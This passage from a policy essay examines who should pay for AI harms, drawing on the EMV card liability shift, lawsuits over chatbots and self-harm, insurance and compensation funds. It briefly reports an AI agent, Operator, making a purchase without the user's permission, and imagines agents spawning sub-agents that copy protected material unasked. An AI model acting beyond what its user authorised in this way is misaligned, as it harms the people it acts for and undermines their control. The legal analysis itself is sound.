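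Liability is harder to assign for safeguards inside an open model, because users can remove them. The original developer should still be liable for the version it released. If it published a model with a certificate for a safeguard the model never had, it should pay for the resulting harm. If someone else removed a working safeguard, liability should move to that person, but a victim may be unable to identify them.

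## What happens when an AI harm cannot be traced to a missing safeguard?

When a harm cannot be traced to a missing safeguard, ordinary law usually leaves the loss with the injured person, because whoever sues has to prove what caused the harm. Card issuers rarely had this problem because a disputed payment came with a record of the amount, time and shop, and a code showing what the terminal could do. AI harms vary widely in how much comparable information they leave.

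| Harm | Size of the loss | When it happened | Record of the safeguard | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment by a logged agent | Exact | Known to the second | In the log | Few |
| Injury after long use of a chatbot | A court has to value it | Over weeks or months | In the developer's systems, if it kept one | Many |
| Biased decisions | Hard to value for each person | At each decision | Tests of the whole system may reveal a gap | Any other reason for refusing that person |
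| Polluted information supply | Unknown | Over years | Scattered among many firms, or nowhere | Everything else people read and hear |

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) similarly grades AI risks by their complexity and how long it takes to respond to them. Private insurers cope best when the victims and costs are easy to identify, and some are testing policies for losses from chatbot errors.

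### A wrong payment, a biased score and a false claim

When OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs without permission, the harm was easy to trace. The reporter whose account it used had a charge for an exact amount and knew he hadn't approved it. If Operator had asked him first, as OpenAI intended, he would presumably have refused.

Bias can be invisible to the people it affects. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of automatic selections from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

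About 29 of every 100 places would therefore have gone to different people. Those people had no way of knowing, because patients who missed out never got a call. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with health records for nearly 50,000 patients. A court with the same data could run a corrected algorithm and identify many of the patients who should have been selected. It would still have to work out what each one lost, since extra care would have kept some out of hospital and made no difference to others.

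Harm from a polluted information supply is even harder to trace to a missing safeguard. Suppose hundreds of AI-written articles wrongly claim that a common painkiller is safe to take with blood thinners. Other AI systems summarise the articles, and people repeat the summaries. A patient takes the painkiller and has a serious bleed. If one developer had installed a filter that caught the claim, the patient would probably have seen it elsewhere. Each developer could argue this, so the patient might lose against all of them even though together they caused the injury.

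### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, alleges that OpenAI removed one safeguard and failed to use another.

The first was a rule that ChatGPT should refuse requests involving self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI had this rule from July 2022 until May 2024, then replaced it with instructions to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not end the conversation. In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section calling for extra care, although ChatGPT was still not supposed to encourage or enable self-harm.

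The second was the ability to stop a dangerous conversation. OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but never ended a conversation. Edelson PC contrasts this with requests for copyrighted text, which ChatGPT refused.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to his family's complaint, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). He had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse of the service and relied on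 its user agreement, IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reported.

His earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question, because a safeguard for people in crisis is meant for users who already have such thoughts. The referrals could help either side. They are evidence that one safeguard was working, but also that ChatGPT had responded to signs of a crisis more than 100 times and the conversations had continued.

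The family's evidence also leaves it uncertain whether a safeguard would have prevented the harm. The moderation system gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of zero. A rule that ended any conversation scoring above 90 per cent would have missed that photograph, though it could have acted on the 23 earlier messages. Nobody can know whether he would then have talked to someone, opened a new conversation or looked elsewhere.

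After a hearing in January 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated the Raine case with similar suits from several counties. In July, lawyers told Judge Ethan Schulman that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). He approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Four more suits followed in October, and an advocacy group behind them expects them to be added to the coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on causation in the Raine case.

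Causation is likely to decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims in suits like this one, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let most claims over another teenager's suicide go ahead against a different chatbot company, Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not test whether the chatbot caused the death.

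Some other claims against OpenAI should be easier to trace. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. A doctor can compare one written schedule with normal practice much more easily than anyone can judge the effect of seven months of conversation.

The same conversations can also raise more than one causal question. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a state lawsuit focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal one on whether it contributed to his. A safeguard might have prevented one death but not the other.

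The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 can avoid part of this problem. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state suing over deception generally doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular person's injury, though any penalties may not go to the people who were hurt.

### Three questions that the card rule answered with two

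Anyone tracing an AI harm to a missing safeguard has to answer three questions:

1. Which system was involved?
2. Was the safeguard missing?
3. Would the safeguard have prevented the harm?

In the Raine case, everyone knows which system was involved. The parties can argue about whether a safeguard was missing, since OpenAI had some protections but not the ones the family wanted. The hardest question is whether the protections the family wanted would have saved Adam Raine.

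AI agents can make harm difficult to trace. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping how the people, firms and AI systems affected one another, and examining each system's safety features as evidence of how much care went into it. This would help a court divide responsibility, but only if someone had recorded what each agent did.

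Applying the card rule required answering only the first two questions. A shop without a chip terminal paid for counterfeit fraud even if the thief could have got past a chip terminal by falling back to the magnetic stripe.

An AI rule could fairly skip the third question if the safeguard would have prevented nearly all harm of the relevant kind. Suppose a cap on refunds would stop 95 of every 100 excessive refunds. A firm that omitted the cap and paid for all 100 would pay about 5 per cent more than the losses its omission caused. If a filter would prevent only 40 of every 100 injuries, a firm that omitted it and paid for all 100 would pay two and a half times as much as it should.

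Chip terminals may not have met this test well, since they left much fraud in place. But wrongly holding a merchant liable usually cost it only a few hundred dollars, and arguing about what the thief would have done at a chip terminal could easily have cost more. Merchants also had over three years to avoid the risk. It is much harder to justify making a firm pay millions for a death that its missing safeguard probably would not have prevented.

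### When a safeguard would have prevented only some of the harm

Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard causes ten injuries per million conversations, each costing the victim $10,000. With the safeguard, it would cause four, but nobody can tell which six injuries the safeguard would have prevented.

In most civil cases, a claimant has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If the safeguard would have prevented six of the ten injuries, each victim can show a 60 per cent chance that it would have helped, so all ten may win in full. If it would have prevented only four, each victim can show a 40 per cent chance, and all ten may lose.

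Proportional liability instead pays each victim the loss multiplied by the probability that the missing safeguard caused it.

| Per million conversations | Safeguard cuts injuries from 10 to 4 | Safeguard cuts injuries from 10 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it would have prevented | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Balance of probabilities: each victim gets | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Balance of probabilities: firm pays | $100,000 | Nothing |
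| Proportional liability: each victim gets | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Proportional liability: firm pays | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Proportional liability makes the firm pay for the total harm its omission caused. This matters most for the weaker safeguard, which is worth up to 4 cents a conversation to society. Under the usual standard, the firm would save nothing by installing it, so a developer might reject several useful safeguards because each prevented less than half the harm.

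Some American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals, requiring evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk. Courts in some states also award partial damages when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. Proportional liability for AI would therefore have some precedent.

The obvious objection is that it pays every victim the wrong amount. With the weaker safeguard, the four people whose injuries were preventable each get $4,000 instead of $10,000, and the six whom the safeguard would not have helped each get $4,000 instead of nothing. A $4,000 claim may also be too small to interest a lawyer unless many victims can sue together.

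The rates are also hard to measure. In a test of one million conversations with the safeguard and one million without it, the difference between six injuries and ten could easily be chance. With ten million of each, a difference between 60 and 100 would be fairly convincing. A large developer has enough conversations for such a test, but it may never learn about injuries that happen after the user logs off.

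An average can hide differences between victims. Suppose the filter that cuts injuries from 10 to 6 works perfectly in English and not at all in other languages. Of the ten victims, the four who were using English should recover in full, and the other six should get nothing for the missing filter. A court should use a probability for the individual case when the evidence allows it, and otherwise use the overall rate.

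### When nobody knows which system it was

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court had to decide what to do when a victim couldn't identify a drug's manufacturer. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell developed a tumour years later. Around 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

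The court let her sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would owe a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the pills. The court later held that each company owed only its own share, so a victim bore the share of any company she hadn't sued.

Dividing liability by market share could help victims of some AI scams. Suppose a criminal uses a cloned voice to trick a woman into sending $100,000, and investigators can't tell which of three voice-cloning services made the recording. The services have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, and only the largest has a certified check that the speaker consented to the cloning. An AI liability shift would charge the other two $30,000 and $20,000, and the woman would have to seek the remaining $50,000 under ordinary law.

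Those shares probably understate the responsibility of the two services without a check. DES pills all had the same formula, but AI products differ. If the largest service produces two fraudulent recordings per million and the others produce ten, the chances that each made this recording are about 17, 50 and 33 per cent. The two uncertified services should then owe about $50,000 and $33,000.

Courts have rarely used market-share liability beyond DES, partly because few other products are so alike from one maker to the next. It also works badly if the criminal could have used a downloaded model, since nobody knows how often people use such models. Market-share liability addresses only which system was involved, so the woman would still need evidence that a consent check would have stopped this criminal, who might have faked the consent too.

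### Presuming that the safeguard would have worked

A court can presume causation and require the firm to disprove it, as the EU's revised product-liability rules provide in some cases. Under an AI liability shift, a victim would show that the safeguard was missing and that the harm was of the kind it addresses. The court would then presume that the safeguard would have prevented the harm.

Unlike a car crash, a conversation with an AI can be replayed. If the developer kept a log, it could run the conversation through the certified filter to see whether the filter would have blocked the dangerous answer. If the filter let the answer through in 95 of 100 attempts, the developer would have a good defence. If it blocked the answer every time, the victim's case would be stronger, though the developer could still argue that the victim would have found the same advice elsewhere.

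The presumption matters less when everyone knows how well the safeguard works. In the example above, a developer could rebut it by pointing out that the weaker safeguard would have prevented only 40 per cent of the injuries. With the stronger one, the victims could win without the presumption. It matters most when nobody has measured how well the safeguard works. The firm may then have to pay simply because neither side can prove whether the safeguard would have prevented the injury.

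That would give firms a reason to measure. But a firm might publish a figure of 40 per cent and withhold one of 60 per cent, so the body that certifies the safeguard should measure and publish the figure itself.

### Keeping the records

A duty to keep logs helps to establish which system was involved and whether its safeguard was running. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, firms will have to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short. The Raines sued in August 2025, but the conversations had begun in September 2024. A firm that deleted its records after six months would have lost everything from before late February by the time they sued.

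Victims also need a right to see the records. Raine's parents learned about the conversations by searching his devices, but a victim who wasn't the user can't do that. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, and the conversations were in his account.

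The main objection to storing conversations is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and crimes, and a hacker could steal or a court could demand any conversation that is stored. When a federal court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case, OpenAI fought the order, citing its users' privacy.

A firm could keep a narrower record for longer, covering which version of the filter was running, how it scored each message and what the system did next. In the Raine case, such a record would have shown that the system flagged messages but never ended a conversation. But without the text, nobody could run the conversation through a different filter. The law could require the firm to keep the safeguard record and let the user decide whether it also keeps the text. That seems a reasonable compromise, although third parties harmed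 by a user would depend on that user having chosen to keep the text.

### Paying without finding the cause

A compensation fund can pay victims when a lawsuit would probably fail. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose AI guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect the financial system. The schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry, would pay quickly when the harm was unforeseeable or when suing would be too expensive or complicated. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to extending strict liability to unforeseeable harms, because they think this would punish developers unduly and discourage innovation.

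A fund still needs to decide who qualifies. The US vaccine injury programme, which began in 1988, uses a table that lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Someone whose injury fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. This works because a vaccination has a date and doctors know which reactions to look for. An AI fund could cover wrong drug doses more easily than suicides, because seven months of conversation with a chatbot has no comparable starting point and depression has many causes.

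Tran doubts whether public money should cover the risks of private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

AI firms could pay into the fund instead, with lower fees for those that install the safeguard, so that they still have a reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example, injuries cost 10 cents per conversation without the stronger safeguard and 4 cents with it. If the fund charged firms those amounts, installing the safeguard would cut a firm's fee by 6 cents per conversation, which equals the cost of the injuries it prevents. Nobody would have to work out which victims the safeguard would have protected. The fund would still need reliable injury rates, and an independent body would have to collect them because firms could lower their fees by hiding injuries.

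Even this would do little about the spread of false or misleading information, because most people who are misled never find out. A charge on firms that spread it might pay for corrections, but someone would first have to decide what counts as false or misleading.

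## Who could write and enforce an AI liability shift, and who could pay?

Only a legislature could realistically write an AI liability shift that let injured third parties claim compensation. The card networks didn't need legislation because every bank and merchant affected by their rule had already agreed to follow it. Model providers and insurers can set similar rules for their own customers, but not for the people those customers might harm. The rule will also do little, whoever writes it, if the firm that has to pay cannot afford to.

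### How the networks bound everyone

The 2015 rule reached small shops through two contracts. Visa's rulebook governs the banks that join its system, and it requires each acquirer to have an agreement with every merchant it serves. That agreement must oblige the merchant to follow Visa's rules on accepting cards, managing risk and processing payments, and must give Visa the right to limit or end the arrangement. Visa can penalize an acquirer that keeps serving a merchant Visa has barred.

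A shop could escape the EMV liability shift only by no longer accepting cards, which few shops could afford to do. Chargebacks enforced the shift without a court.

If an AI developer wrote a liability shift into its terms of service, the terms would bind only the firms and users that accepted them. Someone who had not accepted them, such as the customer who lost a place in the fitness class, would keep her right to sue, but the terms would not normally entitle her to any money. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contractual promise made for her benefit, but a developer has no obvious reason to make one.

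### B & R Supermarket v. Visa

Merchants eventually challenged how the networks had made the rule. In March 2016, B & R Supermarket, a Florida company trading as Milam's Market, led a suit against Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. The merchants alleged that the four had broken antitrust law by agreeing on nearly identical rules that took effect on the same day. American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M* reports that they argued this stopped them from steering customers towards a network with lower fees or more lenient terms. Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks* reports that Milam's and Grove Liquors together received 220 chargebacks in the first nine months and blamed the shift for 212 of them.

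The suit originally also named nine banks and EMVCo. The merchants dropped some claims against the banks, and the court dismissed the rest along with the claims against EMVCo. In 2020 the court let the case proceed as a class action. The class covered every merchant with an unreimbursed chargeback under the shift between 1 October 2015 and 30 September 2017, according to the court's notice in Hispanic PR Wire's *If you are a merchant who incurred an unreimbursed EMV/chip Fraud Liability* (2025). The merchants' experts put the damages at more than $1 billion, and the merchants wanted three times that, according to Mastercard's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The networks' experts disputed liability and damages.

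Discover argued that it had made its own decision and that copying a competitor is not a conspiracy. In September 2024, Judge Margo Brodie refused to end the case without a trial. When Discover asked her to reconsider, she explained in *B & R Supermarket, Inc. v. Visa Inc* that the merchants had no direct evidence that Discover had joined a conspiracy, but had enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to consider. A 2013 internal Discover presentation suggested negotiating with Visa and Mastercard for later dates, and advised against announcing a new date "until all brands agree". Another document showed that the networks had discussed delaying the shift for transit systems. Discover replied that the presentation concerned only debit cards, that negotiating was one of six options in it, and that its actual advice was to wait and see. Brodie left her decision in place.

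All four card networks settled before a jury heard this evidence. American Express paid $20 million and Discover $12.2 million. Visa then agreed to pay $119.7 million and Mastercard $79.8 million in a deal dated 10 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025). The total of $231.7 million was less than a quarter of the damages the merchants' experts had calculated, and the merchants' lawyers asked for about $66 million of it in fees. The networks all denied wrongdoing, and the court gave the settlements final approval in April 2026 without deciding whether the networks had broken the law. The settlements compensate merchants for two years of chargebacks but leave the liability shift in force.

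One of the merchants' grievances was the wait for certification. *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, an account by Robbins LLP, the firm that represented them, says the networks stayed united in their policies despite the delays. A network deciding on its own might have given those merchants longer, if only to win their business.

Suppose four large AI developers agreed that, from a certain date, any business using their models without a certified filter would have to pay for the resulting harm. A business that had to pay could bring much the same claim as Milam's Market, and would look for emails and presentations like Discover's. It is probably safer for developers to agree on what a filter has to do, and for each to decide alone whether customers who leave it out must pay for the harm.

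American insurers are partially exempt from federal antitrust law where states regulate their business, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), states accused insurers of using a boycott to force changes to standard liability policies, and the Supreme Court let part of the case continue. Insurers that jointly refused to cover any AI firm without a particular certificate would risk a similar antitrust suit. A statute would largely avoid this problem, because firms can obey it without agreeing with each other on anything.

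### Who could write the rule for AI?

| Rule-maker | Whom it can bind | Can an injured stranger claim? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Any firm within its jurisdiction | Yes | Slow to pass laws and update them |
| Court | The firms in the case, and later ones through precedent | Yes | Acts only after harm, one case at a time |
| Public buyer | Its suppliers | Only if the contract says so | Covers only what the government buys |
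| Model or cloud provider | Its customers | Only if the contract says so | Has little reason to charge itself |
| Insurer | The firms it insures | Usually only once the insured firm is liable | Can't create liability |

Courts have occasionally come close to a liability shift without any statute. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company had to pay for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. No law required radios, and most tug companies didn't supply them, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could reason the same way about an AI firm that omitted a cheap, proven safeguard, though the firm, like the tug company, would learn that it was liable only after the harm had occurred.

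A government that buys AI systems can set its own terms. A city buying a chatbot to advise people on benefits could require a certified safeguard and make the supplier promise to compensate residents if it left the safeguard out. Other buyers might then ask for the same product, though they wouldn't have to.

Model providers most resemble the card networks. Three of them account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance. A provider could require its business customers to use a certified spending limit, hold a deposit from each one, and cut off any that refused to pay for harm. It would be much less likely to write a rule that made it pay when it omitted a safeguard itself, just as the networks didn't make themselves liable for counterfeit fraud. A business that objected to the provider's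 rules could also switch to a downloadable model, whereas a shop had no equivalent substitute for Visa.

### What insurers do now

An insurer can't make a firm liable to anyone, but it can charge more, or refuse cover, if the firm lacks a safeguard. At present most insurers do neither for AI. Trout and colleagues find that the great majority of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI and aren't priced for it. If the furniture shop's agent gives a customer dangerous advice, the shop's general policy may cover the claim because nobody thought to exclude it.

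A firm with silent coverage pays the same premium whether or not it has a safeguard. Underwriters may also underestimate the risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is weak evidence at best.

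Insurers have started to exclude AI from existing policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear the loss, which might make it more careful if it can pay. But the exclusion applies equally to firms with excellent safeguards and firms with none, and it can leave an injured person with a claim against a firm that has no money.

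Fewer insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. AIUC's insurance for agents depends on its own certificate. In 2025 Armilla, a startup that sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, described cover that would pay out if an AI system became much less accurate than it was at the start, for instance if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Such cover gives the insurer a reason to measure performance before selling the policy, but it would not pay out for a chatbot that had always been wrong 15 per cent of the time.

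Trout and colleagues want insurers to go further by asking which standards a firm has passed an audit against, testing its system before setting a price, and charging less to firms with good safeguards. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so those claims soon go out of date. Insurers have paid for safety work before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

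The report forecasts that insurers could offer AI cover worth billions of dollars per firm by 2030 if they cooperate on incident data and standards. Its lead author works for AIUC, which would profit from a larger market. Other authors come from established insurers and presumably know how difficult this would be, but the report notes that they don't all endorse everything in it.

Insurance could support an AI liability shift, but it can't easily replace one. An insurer charges customers less for using a safeguard only if the safeguard reduces the claims the insurer expects to pay. When a wrongly rejected loan applicant has no realistic claim against anyone, a tool that prevents wrongful rejections saves the insurer nothing.

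### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

People already pay by card through AI agents, so card networks have had to write rules about some AI errors. An agent might buy the wrong water filter for $60 after a customer told it to spend no more than $30.

Visa released its framework for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a firm that helps merchants with disputes, summarises the edition of 24 October. The firm that provides the agent must get the customer's consent, give her instructions an expiry date and buy only within the criteria she set. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days. But rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the provider does, as if she had made the payment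 herself. The provider broke Visa's rules by spending $60, and Visa could expel it from the programme, but the customer is still responsible for the purchase.

Her actual loss is unclear because Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents. Her bank may treat the payment as fraud if she says she never authorised it, or as a dispute over goods if she accepts that her agent placed the order but complains about the filter. In a dispute over goods, the shop would bear the loss unless it could show that the order matched both her instructions and its own listing. The shop could lose $60 because of a mistake it had no way to notice, even if it sold exactly what the agent ordered.

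US law may not help her either. It caps card losses from unauthorised payments, but she gave the agent access to her card. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, uses a similar example to show that a customer may lose the protection she would have after an ordinary theft. No regulator has settled the question.

FBT Gibbons reviewed Mastercard's public rules in spring 2026 and found no mention of agents. Mastercard deals with agents through programmes such as Agent Pay, which issues card credentials tied to a registered agent. American Express has gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The American Express announcement does not specify whether the merchant keeps the money.

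| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief pays through a network's agent programme, and the checks succeed | Issuer |
| A thief types stolen card details into an ordinary checkout | Merchant |
| A registered agent makes a mistake on a Visa card | Cardholder or merchant, depending on how the bank treats the dispute |
| A registered agent makes a mistake on an American Express card | Not the cardholder, if she is eligible |
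| An agent makes a mistake and pays in stablecoins | Customer |

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Stablecoin payments have no chargebacks. Issuers can sometimes freeze the tokens, but most do so only when a court or the police request it.

The agent's provider doesn't appear in the right-hand column. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Users approve each purchase, for instance with Face ID, so they should notice if a filter is priced at twice what they agreed to. But under its terms, OpenAI does not pay for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

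A card network could write an AI liability shift for these mistakes more easily than anyone else, because it already registers the agents, and they pass on a record of what the customer asked for. A network could require providers to use a certified check that compares each order with that record, and make a provider without one pay when an order exceeds the limit. In the example, the $30 limit and the $60 order would both be on file, so nobody would have to examine the model. Providers might respond by leaving the programme and paying through ordinary checkouts or in stablecoins, unless customers or merchants insisted on registered agents. After the B & R case, each network would also be wise to choose its own terms and date.

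### Firms that cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Suppose a startup with $1 million in assets sells a medical chatbot that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A safeguard costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. But the startup can lose only its $1 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by 1 per cent of $1 million, or $10,000. If the safeguard freed the startup from all liability, the reduction would be 2 per cent, or $20,000. Both amounts are less than the $30,000 cost, so the startup would not buy the safeguard.

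Under strict liability, the firm would buy the safeguard if it had at least $3 million in assets. If the safeguard freed it from liability, $1.5 million would be enough. A rule that grants immunity to firms with the safeguard therefore works on somewhat poorer firms, and Shavell found the same advantage in negligence law. Neither rule works on a firm with almost no assets. A rich company can also weaken either rule's effect by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

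Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion and that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Character.AI announced that a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needs court approval. The company expects the service to keep running under its new owner.

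How much injured users or their families receive depends on insurance, earlier settlements and the company's other debts, as well as the sale price. If a company sold for $32 million owed $5 million to each of 20 families, they would get at most 32 cents on the dollar from the sale, and less if lenders with security over the company's assets came first. A buyer in this kind of bankruptcy sale can also usually take the business free of most old claims, and may keep selling the product.

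A startup that may run out of money within two years has little reason to spend on preventing a claim that would reach court in four. This does not mean that Character.AI ignored safety because it expected to fail, or that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. One of the suits also named Google, and a richer second defendant is often a claimant's best hope of being paid in full.

The card system has a way to cover losses when merchants can't pay. Visa requires the acquirer, the bank that signs up a merchant, to check first that the merchant is financially responsible. The acquirer also has its own reason to check, because it bears the loss if the merchant fails. Mastercard in turn guarantees many of the payments between its member banks during the few days they take to settle. It estimated its exposure at $93.4 billion at the end of June 2026, and reduced that by $16.7 billion through arrangements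 such as cash collateral and guarantees from riskier members.

### Compulsory insurance and deposits

A law could give AI firms a similar backer by requiring them to buy insurance. Suppose the startup is strictly liable and has to carry $10 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $200,000 a year without the safeguard and $100,000 with it. The safeguard would save the startup $100,000 a year, which equals the expected harm it prevents, so the startup would pay the $30,000 for it.

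This depends on the insurer being able to see whether the safeguard is running. If the insurer can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the startup saves nothing by installing the safeguard. The startup would then be less careful than it was without insurance, because a claim would no longer threaten even its $1 million. Shavell reached this conclusion in a later paper on compulsory insurance, and it is a good argument for certified safeguards with logs that an insurer can read.

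Compulsory insurance also gives insurers the power to decide who may operate. A startup that couldn't find an insurer would have to close, however good its product, and some insurers would refuse anything unfamiliar because there is so little claims history. The law would also have to limit exclusions, because otherwise a policy could meet the requirement without covering AI errors.

The alternative is a bond, which is money that a firm sets aside in advance and loses if it causes harm. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes one in a scheme for governing AI agents. The firm that deploys an agent posts a bond, and the law caps the firm's liability as long as the agent stays within certified limits and keeps the approval of the people it affects. A large bond also shows those people that the firm is confident in its agent. But unless a fund or an insurer covers losses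 above the cap, the injured person will bear them.

Bonds are expensive for large risks. If the startup had to deposit $10 million at 4 per cent when it could have earned 12 per cent by investing the money in its business, the bond would cost it $800,000 a year, four times the expected harm. A startup with $1 million couldn't post the bond. Bonds make more sense for frequent small losses, such as mistaken purchases. A $10,000 deposit from an agent's provider would cover more than 300 customers who had each overpaid by $30.

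### Losses larger than any firm

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss from an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and the only risk is a defect that hits them all at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but about once in a hundred years it will owe $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the second case.

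This worry is realistic because three providers are behind most deployments. Trout and colleagues recommend that for now insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's provider. That protects the insurers, but the furniture shop's policy might then not cover a bad update from its developer, one of the events the shop can do least about. A law that required insurance would have to make the developer bear those losses.

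Some possible losses are beyond the whole industry. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. They suggest several ways to prepare:

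- a mutual, an insurer that the leading developers would own together, so that each had a reason to watch the others' safety;
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens;
- a government backstop, under which the state pays losses above a certain level.

Each American nuclear reactor's owner buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all the owners would have to contribute to a common fund. Together, the insurance and the fund would provide about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that. The same amount would cover less than a sixth of a $100 billion AI catastrophe.

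These arrangements would help pay victims, but a backstop does little to make a developer more careful. Liability gives a developer that could pay at most $50 billion the same incentive to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe as a $1 trillion one. Shavell's case for regulation is strongest when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay.

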